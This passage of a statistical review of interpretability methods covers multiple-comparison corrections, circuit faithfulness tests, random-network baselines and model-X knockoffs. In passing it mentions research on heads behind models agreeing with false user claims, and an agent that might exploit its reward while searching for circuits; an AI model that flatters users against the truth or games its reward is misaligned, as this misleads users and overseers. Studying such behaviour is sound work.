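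A head with a small real effect will pass in some draws and fail in others, so this variation doesn't prove that more than 5% of the discoveries were false. But a reader who saw only the list of 23 couldn't tell that nine of its entries depend on the draw. Mazaheri's claim about one head holds up partly because that head has a larger effect than any of the unstable components under every assignment.

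### Finding and testing on the same prompts

If no head matters and the 144 tests are independent, the smallest p-value has a median of about 0.005. A researcher who looks at all the heads, picks the most striking one, and reports its p-value as if it were the only test will therefore usually seem to have strong evidence. Neuroscientists call this circular analysis. Bonferroni, Holm, BH and BY all prevent it as long as $m$ counts every candidate head.

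That count is hard to determine when the search was informal. A researcher may have looked at plots, moved a threshold, or dropped a layer that seemed uninteresting. Data splitting avoids the problem. The researcher searches one set of prompts in any way they like, then runs the tests on a second set left untouched until the list is final. If the search yields ten heads, Bonferroni's threshold on the second set is 0.05/10 = 0.005 instead of 0.00035.

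Splitting the data reduces power. If head D had the same average effect and standard deviation on half the prompts, its average effect would be 2.6 standard errors from zero, with a p-value of about 0.01, and would not meet even the looser threshold. When the search consists only of testing all 144 heads with a fixed score, correcting over all of them on the full data may therefore be better. Splitting is more useful when nobody can list everything the researcher tried. The two sets should also contain different templates, because otherwise results that depend on quirks of the templates will appear in both.

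In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) studied how Llama3-70B continues patterns such as ABA and ABB with arbitrary words. They scored heads by patching on 20 prompts, then ablated them cumulatively on 20 others, starting with the highest-scoring head. For comparison, they ablated the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers. This tests the top heads only as a group. A group of 50 can do well even if only ten of its heads affect the behavior, so the result doesn't limit the share of heads that were wrongly included.

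Mazaheri's study first screened 26 components on 20 passages and selected layer 39, then ran a second screen on 25 passages and selected a head within that layer. Later experiments used larger sets, so most of their passages had played no part in the selection. One of these experiments patched the residual stream at layer 39 and measured how much more often the model then gave the answer implied by the donor passage than another wrong answer. The difference was 0.400 on the 25 passages used for selection and 0.364 on 55 new ones (interval 0.236 to 0.491), so selection had inflated it little, if at all. This confirms that layer 39 has an effect but not that it was the right layer to pick, and Mazaheri points out that another screen might have chosen differently.

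### Choosing the metric and the ablation

A researcher who tries three replacement values and four scores analyzes each head in 12 ways. If the analyses were independent and the head had no effect, the chance that at least one would give a p-value below 0.05 is $1 - 0.95^{12}$, or 46%. The analyses are surely correlated, which lowers that figure, but reporting only the best one still makes its p-value too small. A researcher who wants to be free to report any of the 12 can count each as a separate test. For the 144 heads in GPT-2 small, that makes 1,728 tests and a Bonferroni threshold of 0.00003.

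Mazaheri's results indicate how much the choice of score can matter. Mazaheri uses three readouts, including percentile rank, which hardly distinguishes first place from twenty-fifth in a vocabulary of 248,320 tokens, and logarithmic rank, which does distinguish them. Measured by logarithmic rank, patching the residual stream at layer 39 in the main task had at least 24.8 times the effect of patching any tested component before layer 36. By percentile rank, the ratio was between 1.1 and 2.7, and every confidence interval included 1. In the object-tracking task, between 15 and 29 of 42 components passed BH, depending on the readout and the donor assignment. Mazaheri reports all three readouts and treats any conclusion that holds under only one of them as a fact about the measure.

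The choice of which prompts to keep can also affect the result. Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, extended Yang and colleagues' analysis to smaller models and to prompts with fewer examples. The original method could discard any prompt on which the model gave the right answer a probability below 0.9. Smaller models seldom reach that level after only one or two examples, so Wessel kept every prompt the model answered correctly, in every condition. The reason for this choice doesn't depend on which heads turn out significant, but the choice changes the claim, which now concerns only prompts the model answers correctly.

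### The smallest p-value a permutation test can give

Many studies don't use a t distribution and instead compare an effect with effects obtained at random. Jiang compared the damage from ablating a probe's direction with the damage from ablating each of $N = 500$ random directions, using

$$p = \frac{b+1}{N+1},$$

where $b$ is now the number of random directions that do at least as much damage. The ones in the formula count the probe's direction as one of the $N+1$ candidates. If it is no different from the others, each position in the ranking is equally likely, which makes the p-value valid. The smallest value the formula can give is $1/(N+1)$, here 1/501 or about 0.002, however large the damage.

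For a single test this floor is harmless. For a search through an SAE with 32,768 features, it is a serious obstacle. Suppose $k$ features reach the floor. BH can report them only if

$$\frac{1}{N+1} \le \frac{kq}{m}, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad k \ge \frac{m}{q(N+1)}.$$

With $m = 32{,}768$, $q = 0.1$ and $N = 500$, the right-hand side is 654.05, so at least 655 features must reach the floor for BH to report any. If no feature mattered, about 32,768/501 ≈ 65 would reach it by chance, and BH at 0.1 requires ten times as many. For an SAE with 50 features that matter a great deal, BH would probably return an empty list.

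With 500 random baselines, the smallest possible p-value is 1/501. If a researcher tests 144 heads with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure at a false discovery rate of 10%, three heads with that p-value are enough to report all three. With 32,768 features, the minimum rises to 655, and reporting a single feature would require 327,679 baselines. Under the Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure, the minimum with 500 baselines is more than 7,000 features.

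The number of independent prompts can also limit how small a p-value can be. A *sign-flip test* simulates the null hypothesis by reversing the signs of randomly chosen effects and recomputing the average. With 15 template averages, there are only $2^{15} = 32{,}768$ ways to assign the signs, so no p-value can be smaller than about 0.00003. That is small enough for Bonferroni over 144 heads, but not for finding a single feature among 32,768.

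P-values computed from a formula such as the t distribution can be arbitrarily small, but tiny ones depend on the far tail of the distribution, which is hard to check with few prompts. Another option is to test fewer features. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) keeps only the features with the highest average activation. This selection isn't circular because it doesn't use the labels used in the later test, but it will miss a rare feature that matters.

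### What published corrections cover

Jiang (2026) applied Holm's method to eight ablation tests, covering two tasks, two models and two kinds of random direction. All the corrected p-values were at most 0.02. The smallest p-value each test could produce was 1/501, which becomes 0.016 when multiplied by eight, so the corrected results could hardly have been stronger. The correction does not cover the earlier search, in which a probe chose a layer and a direction for each model. The search does not bias the p-values, because Jiang measured the ablations on freshly generated sequences. However, the guarantee applies only to the chosen directions and gives no information about the layers that the probe passed over.

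Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, looked for attention heads that respond to false statements both when a model judges them and when a user asserts them and wants agreement. For each task, Pandey ranked a model's heads by how much their output differs between true and false statements, and kept roughly the top $\sqrt{N}$ of $N$ heads. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 208 heads, this gave two lists of 15 with 13 heads in common. Pandey then tested the shared heads as a group, using three interventions in each of six models, and applied BH to the 18 p-values, of which 14 passed at 0.05.

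The heads were selected earlier by a cut-off on rank, which this correction doesn't cover. BH over the 18 cells therefore limits the expected share of false claims about models and interventions, but not the share of the 13 heads that don't matter. The correction changed none of the verdicts, because the four failures have corrected values of 0.42 or more, so their original p-values were at least 0.35. Elsewhere Pandey reports p-values of exactly 0 from 2,000 random resamples, where the formula above would give about 0.0005.

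Correcting only the p-values in the final table can change nothing. If all $m$ of them are already at most $q$, the largest meets its BH threshold of $mq/m = q$, and BH keeps them all. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) applied BH to its 30 headline results, and all 30 passed. The paper calls the procedure "a weak sieve in practice" for such a list and gives more weight to the stricter corrections made within each experiment.

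Some recent studies do correct over everything they searched. Moghadasi and Ghaderi applied Holm's method across all 24,576 SAE features, though they were testing for association. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) tested every attention head at every saved checkpoint in two small models. It checked whether each head attends to a word that clarifies an ambiguous one more than the head's general tendency to attend to the previous word would explain. After an FDR correction across all heads and checkpoints, 11 heads remained significant in the larger model. These tests, too, measure where a head attends rather than the effect of removing it.

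Wessel's study comes closest to the direct route. For each head, Wessel computed a patching score on up to 200 pairs of prompts. The test reverses the sign of each pair's scores with probability one half, recomputes every head's average, and records the largest. After 5,000 repetitions, the 95th percentile of these maxima is the threshold that a head's real average must exceed. If no head had an effect, the chance that any head passes would be only 5%, so the test controls the family-wise error rate over all 208 heads of Gemma 2-2B. Reversing all of a pair's scores together preserves the dependence between heads, so the method, unlike BH, needs no assumption about that dependence. The resolution limit doesn't apply either, because the threshold is a percentile of the maxima and no single head needs a tiny p-value.

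With ten examples in the prompt, 29 of the 208 heads passed. Wessel copied the activations of 16 of them into prompts that contained no examples, and the model's accuracy on ABA patterns rose from 1% to 56%. When the activations came from 16 random heads outside the circuit, accuracy was below 1%.

The test assumes that the scores of a head without an effect are distributed symmetrically around zero, which is a stronger assumption than a mean of zero. It also uses the same threshold for every head, so noisy heads can hide a small but consistent effect elsewhere. Its 5% error rate applies to one search, but Wessel looked for three types of head at four prompt lengths in three models and describes no correction across these 36 searches. If each search used its own 5% threshold, the expected number that wrongly identify at least one head could be as high as 1.8.

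Mazaheri applied BH to all the components in each sweep, between 12 and 42 at a time, so the correction covers the search within a sweep. The sweeps over 42 components include whole attention blocks and single heads inside them. With no assumption about dependence, BH at a nominal 5% guarantees only that the FDR in these sweeps is at most 22%. Mazaheri also tested 96 heads, 24 in each of four layers, for a change in attention to the passage when the question required the passage's language. After BH correction, 94 of them showed a significant change. With so few true nulls, FDR control could not single out layer 39. Mazaheri compared layers instead and found that the median change in layer 39 was 1.9 times the median in the other three, but gave no p-value for the difference. The sampling unit for a claim about a layer is the layer, and the study measured four.

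## Random circuits and random networks as the standard of comparison

Wang and colleagues' circuit reproduces 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference. Readers can't judge that result without knowing how well other sets of heads do, which a separate p-value for each head doesn't tell them. Researchers therefore compare a proposed circuit with circuits drawn at random from the same model, or repeat the whole analysis on a network with random weights.

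### Five tests for a proposed circuit

Shi and colleagues developed the first full set of such tests and applied them to six circuits. Two come from Tracr, a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights, so the correct circuit is known in advance. One reverses a sequence, and the other computes the share of tokens that are the letter x. The other four are published circuits from trained transformers. GPT-2 small contains the indirect object circuit and the greater-than circuit, which completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a number above 73. Small attention-only models contain the induction circuit, which continues a repeated sequence, and the docstring circuit, which predicts the next variable name in a code comment.

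*Equivalence.* Let $\Delta$ be the circuit's score minus the full model's score on a random prompt. The null hypothesis is

$$\left|\,\mathbb{P}(\Delta > 0) - \tfrac12\,\right| < \epsilon,$$

with $\epsilon = 0.1$, so the circuit should beat the model on between 40% and 60% of prompts. The test counts wins and ignores their size. A circuit that falls short by 0.001 on every prompt fails, while one that is off by 3 in either direction equally often passes. A perfect copy never beats the model, so it would fail too. For this reason Shi and colleagues did not run the test on the two compiled circuits and simply credited them with a pass.

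If the circuit alone produces the behavior, the rest of the model should be unable to perform the task without it. The independence test's null hypothesis is that the score of this remainder is statistically independent of the full model's score. Shi and colleagues measure dependence with a statistic that also detects nonlinear relations, and they obtain a p-value by shuffling the full model's scores among the prompts. However, a remainder that can perform the task could still pass. If its logit difference were exactly 2 on every prompt, it would always give the right name the higher logit, but its score would be constant and therefore independent of the full model's.

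The minimality criterion requires that a circuit have no unnecessary edges. Testing it requires knowing how much the score changes when an unnecessary edge is removed, but nobody knows which edges are unnecessary. Shi and colleagues therefore create some by "inflating" the circuit. They add a random path from input to output that contains at least one new edge, remove one of the new edges, and record the average change in the score. They did this 10,000 times for each GPT-2 circuit and 1,000 times for each of the others. For each edge of the original circuit, the null hypothesis is that removing it has a probability above 0.9 of changing the score more than removing a random added edge does. Rejecting the null means that the edge is unnecessary. They apply a Bonferroni correction across all the edges tested.

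This standard is demanding because an edge that matters more than 85% of the added edges do still counts as unnecessary. It also assumes that the added paths contribute nothing. If the circuit lacks something the model needs, some added edges will supply it, so the reference changes will be larger and genuine edges will look unnecessary.

*Sufficiency.* Here the comparison is with random circuits, which Shi and colleagues build by collecting random paths from input to output until they have a chosen number of edges. The null hypothesis is that the proposed circuit is more faithful than a random one with probability below 0.9. They draw 100 random circuits and count the wins, $W$. If the true probability were exactly 0.9, then

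$$\mathbb{P}(W \ge 95) = 0.058 \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{P}(W \ge 96) = 0.024,$$

so a circuit needs 96 wins out of 100 to pass at the 0.05 level. A circuit that really is better than 95% of random circuits would get there only 44% of the time.

The *partial necessity* test applies the same count to the damage caused by removing a circuit. Shi and colleagues compare how much the model's behavior changes when they remove the proposed circuit with how much it changes when they instead remove a random circuit of the same size.

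### How the six circuits did

The table gives the results of the first three tests. Each percentage is the share of prompts on which the circuit beat the full model.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Pass by design | Pass (p = 1.000) | Pass |
| Induction | Fail (3%) | Pass (p = 0.669) | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail (24%) | Fail (p = 0.01) | Fail |
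| Greater-than | Fail (7%) | Fail (p = 0.000) | Fail |
| Docstring | Fail (10%) | Fail (p = 0.01) | Unclear |

Shi and colleagues present these results as ticks and crosses, where a tick must mean that the circuit passed. Their caption defines a tick as a rejected null hypothesis, but the compiled circuits have ticks for independence with p-values of 1.000, and the appendix counts retaining the null as passing. It is less clear whether the docstring circuit passed the minimality test. It has a tick and the main text agrees, but the appendix lists only the induction and compiled circuits as minimal and adds that fewer than half of the docstring edges stand out from the reference edges.

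To see how much the failures of minimality matter, Shi and colleagues removed edges one at a time, starting with those whose removal changed the score least. They could remove about half the edges in the greater-than circuit and about 20% of those in the indirect object circuit with little loss of faithfulness. If all the removable edges are false discoveries, the published greater-than circuit has an FDP of about 0.5. Conmy and colleagues had used these circuits as the ground truth for judging automated discovery, so some of the edges that ACDC "missed" may not have belonged in the circuits.

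All four published circuits did much better when compared with random circuits. The indirect object and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the full model's edges, and the other two were more faithful than random circuits containing 30%. Even large random circuits can be less faithful because they often omit an edge necessary for the task. Removing any of the four circuits also did significantly more damage than removing random edges from the rest of the model. The docstring circuit no longer passed this test when the random edges could come from anywhere in the model, including the circuit.

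But the damage comparison has a flaw. For the two GPT-2 circuits, replacing the activations along every edge with those from a corrupted prompt did less damage than replacing only those along the circuit's edges. This did not happen when the replacement values were zeros. A likely reason is that replacing every activation reproduces the model's normal run on the corrupted prompt, whereas replacing only some mixes signals from two prompts in a way that never occurs naturally. Some of a circuit's apparent necessity may therefore be the spoofing that Li and Janson describe.

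### Passing by failing to reject

In the equivalence, independence and minimality tests, a circuit passes when the test does *not* reject the null hypothesis. The 5% level limits how often an ideal circuit fails but not how often a flawed one passes, which is the error that someone relying on the circuit would worry about.

With too few prompts, any circuit passes the equivalence test. Even a circuit that loses to the model on every prompt in a six-prompt study passes, because the p-value is $0.6^6 + 0.4^6 = 0.051$. A circuit that beats the model on only 30% of prompts in the long run would pass 89% of the time with 20 prompts and more than a third of the time with 100. The Bonferroni correction in the minimality test also favors the circuit, because its stricter threshold makes unnecessary edges harder to detect.

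Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real departure from the ideal. This makes the induction circuit's p-value of 0.669 hard to interpret. The rest of the model may be unrelated to the task, or 40 sequences of text may have been too few to show a relation.

Reversing the null hypothesis would fix this, as with the margin tests for single heads. The null would be that the circuit beats the model on less than 40% or more than 60% of prompts, and rejecting it would establish equivalence with a 5% error rate. If the circuit wins exactly half the time, the test would need roughly 200 prompts for the circuit to pass four times in five. Reversing the independence test is harder because it first requires deciding how much dependence is negligible.

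### How easy it is to beat a random circuit

In the sufficiency and partial necessity tests, a circuit passes only if the test rejects the null, so the 5% level does limit undeserved passes. But random circuits of the same size are a weak standard of comparison, because a small random set of edges is unlikely to contain the several consecutive edges that carry a name from the start of the sentence to the output. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared each of 75 discovered circuits with 100 random edge sets of the same size. Every circuit outperformed all 100, so the comparison gave no basis for choosing between the circuits.

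Comparison with random circuits can still expose a score that would be high for any set of edges. *MechRL* (2026), which trains a reinforcement learning agent to search for circuits, compares them with random subgraphs of the same size because the agent might learn to exploit its reward without finding anything real. Random circuits also show where the bottom of a faithfulness scale is. In *Query Circuits* (2025), random circuits scored about 0.1 to 0.2 on two multiple-choice exams, not 0. The rest of the model scored about the same after a discovered circuit was removed, so that score isn't evidence that the circuit missed something important.

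The comparison is also uneven because researchers search for the proposed circuit but draw the others at random. If a researcher draws 1,000 random circuits and keeps the most faithful, that circuit should be more faithful than about 999 of every 1,000 new random circuits, so it would easily pass the sufficiency test. The test would correctly show that the circuit is more faithful than 90% of random circuits, but this would be no evidence that the model has a dedicated mechanism for the task.

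A fairer comparison repeats the search on data in which there is nothing to find. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) does this with matched pairs of prompts, one labeled high and the other low. In each of 99 trials, it swaps the labels within each pair with probability one half, then repeats the selection of components. The selection made with the real labels did better than all 99, for a p-value of 0.01, the smallest that 99 trials allow. The study's design allowed this test for only one of its targets. The test also takes a lot of compute, because every trial includes a full search.

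### A dead salmon and an untrained network

In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. They tested 8,064 voxels (small cubes of the scanned volume) for a difference in signal between the photographs and rest. At an uncorrected threshold of 0.001, about eight voxels would be expected to be significant by chance. They found 16, several of them in a cluster inside the brain cavity. When they controlled either the FDR or the FWER, no voxels were significant, even at a level of 0.25.

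The salmon study was aimed at common practice in neuroscience. In the journal version, Bennett, Baird and colleagues counted how many brain-imaging articles from 2008 had corrected for multiple comparisons. The share was 60% to about 75% in five journals and 21% at one conference poster session. Many of the uncorrected studies relied on a stricter threshold and a minimum cluster size, as the salmon study did.

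*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reproduces the effect with a BERT model whose weights are random. The experiment runs 300 sentences from film reviews through the model, averages the activations over each sentence, and reduces each layer's averages to their principal components, the directions in which they vary most. It then tests every component in every layer for a correlation with the review's sentiment. Some of the correlations are significant at the 0.05 level. The experiment deliberately omits any correction for multiple comparisons. According to the paper, these weak correlations should vanish under Bonferroni or BH, as the salmon's voxels did.

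The probe also predicted sentiment from this random BERT, and no correction for multiple testing will remove that result, because the activations contain the information it uses. Testing on more reviews would only make the result more significant. Unlike the salmon's brain, which contains no trace of the photographs, an untrained network's activations contain the text in scrambled form. Even a random network gives "wonderful" and "terrible" different vectors, and some of the difference survives the random layers above.

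### Testing against random weights

The obvious response is to compare the trained network with untrained ones instead of with chance. The researcher runs the full analysis on the trained network and on $B$ copies with fresh random weights, then computes the p-value from the trained network's rank among the copies, using the same formula as for Jiang's random directions. Any finding that depends only on the architecture and the text should also appear in the random copies.

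This kind of check is older than mechanistic interpretability. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), Adebayo and colleagues introduced it in 2018 for saliency maps, which highlight the pixels a classifier supposedly relied on. They randomized the network's weights in one check and trained it on random labels in another. Only two of the methods they examined fully passed. The rest produced much the same maps whether or not the network had learned anything.

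*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applied the test to three probing tasks, with 100 random networks each. The first was again sentiment, now with 1,000 sentences. Every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing. The later layers also tended to do better than the random networks, but no layer did significantly better. The second task was to identify parts of speech. Only the middle layers beat the random networks, and by much less than they beat guessing. The other layers do contain information about parts of speech, but the test gives no evidence that they computed it, since much of it is already present in the vectors for individual words.

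The paper's third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using Pythia-160M, a small language model. This time the random networks kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input, and only the layers above them were randomized. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variance in location ($R^2 \approx 0.45$). The random layers lowered this to about 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly. By the last layers, the trained model was about 25 standard deviations above the random ones. The number of standard deviations is so large because the random networks hardly differ from each other. In terms of $R^2$, the gain from training was modest, and most of the apparent "map of the world" was in the embeddings.

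### What each kind of randomization rules out

Keeping the embeddings changed the null hypothesis from "the network learned nothing" to "the layers above the embeddings learned nothing relevant". Randomizing something else would rule out a different explanation.

| What the researcher randomizes | What stays the same | Explanation that a rejection excludes |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | Architecture and text | An untrained network would give the same result |
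| All weights except the embeddings | Also the trained token vectors | The information was already in the token vectors |
| One block | All other blocks | What this block learned is irrelevant |
| The axes of a layer's activations, by a random rotation | Distances and angles between activations | Any direction would do as well as this neuron |
| The pairing of input and output weights in an MLP | Every individual weight vector | The weight vectors would give the same result in any pairing |
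| The labels | The trained network and its activations | The activations match the labels by chance |

A rotation suits claims about single neurons. It can't test an ordinary linear probe, because the probe can learn the rotated direction. The pairing test comes from *Reader–Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs* (2026). Each neuron in an MLP has one set of weights that determines what it responds to and another that determines what it adds to the residual stream. The paper shuffles the second set among the neurons of each block 999 times and compares the trained pairing with the shuffled ones. Because the shuffled networks keep the same weights, a difference can't be due to the weights' size or overall distribution, as it could be with fresh random weights.

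None of these comparisons directly yields an error rate for a list of heads. A copy of GPT-2 small with random weights has not learned to predict "Mary" over "John", so patching its heads should hardly change the logit difference, and almost any head in the trained model would look exceptional by comparison. Setting the threshold from the largest effect in each random copy, as Wessel did with sign flips, would limit the chance of a false report if the *whole* network were random. It would not limit that chance for a useless head in a network that has learned the task, because the other 143 heads have changed what that head receives and what happens to its output.

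### Random networks and SAE features

For SAE features, the result of comparing trained and random networks can depend on what one measures. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. A language model wrote an explanation of each feature, then used it to judge whether the feature was active on marked words in a text. The scores for trained and random networks overlapped for the largest model, but the random networks scored noticeably lower for the smallest models.

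Heap and colleagues included a control in which a word received a new random vector each time it occurred. Scores then fell to near chance, which suggests that the explanations succeed largely because features respond to particular words, as they can in both random and trained networks. A second measure did distinguish the networks, because features in later layers were active on a wider range of words in the trained models but still on only one or a few in the random ones. Heap and colleagues also point out that a random network still computes something, so an SAE that finds simple features there may be describing it correctly.

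The results also depended on how the random weights were drawn. Copies with random weights that had the same mean and variance as the trained ones resembled the trained model more closely than copies with Pythia's actual initial weights did. A researcher who used only the initial weights might attribute a difference to learning when it comes from the scale of the weights.

Researchers can also randomize the interpretability tool instead of the model. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs in which either the direction each feature writes or the pattern that activates it was fixed at random. In a third version, the directions could move only slightly from their random starting values. These SAEs came close to fully trained ones on explanation scores (0.87 against 0.90 for the fully trained SAEs) and on predicting concepts from single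 features (0.69 against 0.72). They did about as well at changing a specific fact in the model's output by editing features (0.73 against 0.72).

The editing result limits what any list of features chosen by ablation can show. Suppose a researcher tests all 73,728 features of one of these SAEs and reports those with a significant effect, validly controlling the FDR at 10%. Most of the reported features would change the model's answers when ablated. But ablating a feature can have a real effect even if its direction is still close to a random starting point, so the FDR guarantee would not show that the model itself uses those features as units.

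## Model-X knockoffs and the testing of input features

A *knockoff* is a synthetic copy of a variable that serves as that variable's own control. The researcher makes it without looking at the outcome, and it keeps the variable's relations to the other variables. If a selection method often ranks knockoffs above the real variables, it is picking up noise. Researchers can estimate how many discoveries are false by counting how often this happens. Random circuits and random networks, which are controls for a whole analysis, rarely give an error rate for a list of discoveries.

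Barber and Candès (2015) introduced knockoffs in *Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs*, for linear models with at least as many observations as variables. Candès, Fan and colleagues (2016) removed both restrictions in *Panning for Gold* with *model-X knockoffs*. The researcher must know the distribution of the variables, X, but nothing about how the outcome, Y, depends on them.

The method also avoids p-values, which can be badly wrong when there are many variables. Candès and colleagues simulated logistic regressions with 500 observations and 200 variables. The standard p-value for a variable with no effect fell below 0.001 in 1.5% to 2.3% of runs, at least 15 times as often as it should.

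### What a knockoff has to satisfy

Suppose a researcher has $m$ variables $X_1, \dots, X_m$, such as measurements of patients, and an outcome $Y$, such as whether each patient has a disease. The null hypothesis for $X_j$ is that it is independent of $Y$ given the other variables, written $X_j \perp Y \mid X_{-j}$. This null can be false even if $X_j$ is uncorrelated with $Y$. If $Y$ is 1 when exactly one of two fair coins lands heads, neither coin alone helps to predict $Y$, but both nulls are false because each coin determines $Y$ once the other is known.

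The knockoffs $\tilde X_1, \dots, \tilde X_m$ must meet two conditions. Under the *swap condition*, exchanging any of the variables with their own knockoffs leaves the joint distribution of all $2m$ variables unchanged. With two variables, exchanging the first with its knockoff gives

$$(\tilde X_1, X_2, X_1, \tilde X_2) \overset{d}{=} (X_1, X_2, \tilde X_1, \tilde X_2),$$

where $\overset{d}{=}$ means "has the same distribution as". The knockoffs must also be independent of the outcome given the original variables, $\tilde X \perp Y \mid X$. This holds automatically if the researcher makes them without using $Y$.

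Shuffling a variable among the patients usually violates the swap condition. Suppose blood pressure affects the disease, while weight has no effect of its own but correlates with blood pressure. Shuffled weights no longer correlate with blood pressure, so the real weights would predict the disease better than the shuffled ones, and weight would look important. A proper knockoff of weight has the same correlation with blood pressure as weight itself.

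If the variables are independent, a fresh draw of each is a valid knockoff. If they are jointly normal with mean zero and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the researcher can draw

$$\tilde X \mid X \sim \mathcal{N}\big(X - D\Sigma^{-1}X,\; 2D - D\Sigma^{-1}D\big),$$

where $D$ is a diagonal matrix small enough to make the second term a valid covariance. For other distributions, Candès and colleagues give a sequential algorithm. It draws each knockoff from the distribution of $X_j$ given all the other variables and the knockoffs drawn so far, which can be hard to compute.

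Power depends on how much each knockoff differs from its original, and strong correlations between variables keep knockoffs close to their originals. If two standardized variables have a correlation of 0.99 and both knockoffs are equally correlated with their originals, that correlation must be at least 0.98.

### From scores to a list

The researcher fits a prediction method to all $2m$ variables and computes an importance score, $Z_j$ for each variable and $\tilde Z_j$ for its knockoff. The score could be the size of a regression coefficient or a quantity computed from a neural network's weights. The statistic $W_j = Z_j - \tilde Z_j$ is large and positive when the variable looks much more important than its knockoff. Other formulas for $W_j$ are allowed if exchanging $X_j$ with its knockoff flips the sign of $W_j$ and leaves the other statistics unchanged.

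The *knockoff+* procedure reports every variable with $W_j \ge \tau$. To set this cut-off, let $N^+(t)$ be the number of variables with $W_j \ge t$, and $N^-(t)$ the number with $W_j \le -t$. Then $\tau$ is the smallest positive $t$ for which

$$\frac{1 + N^-(t)}{N^+(t)} \le q.$$

The fraction is an estimate of the FDP at cut-off $t$. If no cut-off brings it down to $q$, the procedure reports nothing.

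For example, suppose 14 variables have these statistics, from largest to smallest absolute value: 9.1, 8.4, 7.0, 6.2, 5.5, 4.8, −4.1, 3.9, 3.3, 2.9, 2.6, −1.7, 1.2 and −0.8. The table gives the estimate at several cut-offs.

| Cut-off $t$ | Variables with $W_j \ge t$ | Variables with $W_j \le -t$ | Estimated FDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | 5 | 0 | 1/5 = 0.20 |
| 4.8 | 6 | 0 | 1/6 = 0.17 |
| 4.1 | 6 | 1 | 2/6 = 0.33 |
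| 2.9 | 9 | 1 | 2/9 = 0.22 |
| 2.6 | 10 | 1 | 2/10 = 0.20 |
| 1.7 | 10 | 2 | 3/10 = 0.30 |
| 0.8 | 11 | 3 | 4/11 = 0.36 |

At $q = 0.2$, the smallest cut-off that qualifies is 2.6, and the procedure reports ten variables. At $q = 0.1$, no cut-off qualifies, so the procedure reports no variables, even though the six statistics largest in absolute value are all positive.

### Why the signs of null variables are fair coins

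If $X_j$ is null, exchanging it with its knockoff leaves the joint distribution of the data, including $Y$, unchanged. But the exchange flips the sign of $W_j$, so $W_j$ is as likely to be negative as positive. Candès and colleagues prove the stronger result that, given the magnitudes of all the statistics, the signs of the null ones are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative. About as many null statistics should therefore lie above $t$ as below $-t$. The total number of statistics below $-t$ includes any non-null ones there, so it tends to overestimate the number of false discoveries.

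The "+1" makes this argument exact. Let $V^+$ be the number of null variables with $W_j \ge \tau$, let $V^-$ be the number with $W_j \le -\tau$, and let $R$ be the number of variables reported. Then

$$\mathrm{FDP} = \frac{V^+}{1+V^-}\cdot\frac{1+V^-}{R} \le q\cdot\frac{V^+}{1+V^-}.$$

If the cut-off were fixed and $k$ null variables had statistics at least that large in absolute value, $V^+$ would be distributed as the number of heads in $k$ fair coin tosses, with $V^- = k - V^+$. The expected value of $V^+/(1+V^-)$ would then be $1 - 2^{-k}$, which is below 1. The real cut-off depends on the data, since it is the first value of $t$ that qualifies as $t$ rises from zero. A martingale argument shows that stopping this way keeps the expected value at or below 1, so the FDR is at most $q$.

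This proof works for any number of observations and any relation between $X$ and $Y$. Unlike the proof for BH, it requires no assumption about dependence between tests. A bad prediction method reduces power but doesn't affect the error guarantee.

### At least 1/q discoveries or none

The numerator of the knockoff+ fraction is never below 1, so a cut-off can qualify only if

$$\frac{1}{N^+(t)} \le q, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad N^+(t) \ge \frac{1}{q}.$$

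At $q = 0.1$, knockoff+ selects either no variables or at least ten. It therefore cannot select a circuit of just three heads, however strong their effects or large the dataset. Selecting only three variables requires $q$ to be at least 1/3.

Some researchers drop the "+1" to allow shorter lists. Candès and colleagues show that this version controls only a modified FDR, the expected value of $V^+/(R + 1/q)$. At $q = 0.1$, a list of three variables that are all false discoveries counts as 3/13, or 23%, false instead of 100%. The difference is greatest when every variable is null. The statistic with the largest absolute value is then positive with probability one half, and whenever it is positive, the version without the "+1" reports at least one variable. Its true FDR is therefore at least 50%, whatever $q$ is.

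### When the distribution is an estimate

Researchers seldom know the joint distribution of their variables exactly. Barber, Candès and Samworth (2018), in *Robust inference with knockoffs*, worked out how much an error in it can raise the FDR. Let $P_j$ be the true distribution of $X_j$ given the other variables and $Q_j$ the researcher's estimate. Over $n$ observations, define

$$\widehat{\mathrm{KL}}_j = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{P_j(X_{ij} \mid X_{i,-j})\; Q_j(\tilde X_{ij} \mid X_{i,-j})}{Q_j(X_{ij} \mid X_{i,-j})\; P_j(\tilde X_{ij} \mid X_{i,-j})}.$$

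This quantity measures how strongly the data reveal which of the two columns is the real variable, and it is zero when the estimate is perfect. For knockoff+,

$$\mathrm{FDR} \le \min_{\epsilon \ge 0}\Big\{ q\,e^{\epsilon} + \mathbb{P}\big(\max_{j\ \text{null}} \widehat{\mathrm{KL}}_j > \epsilon\big)\Big\}.$$

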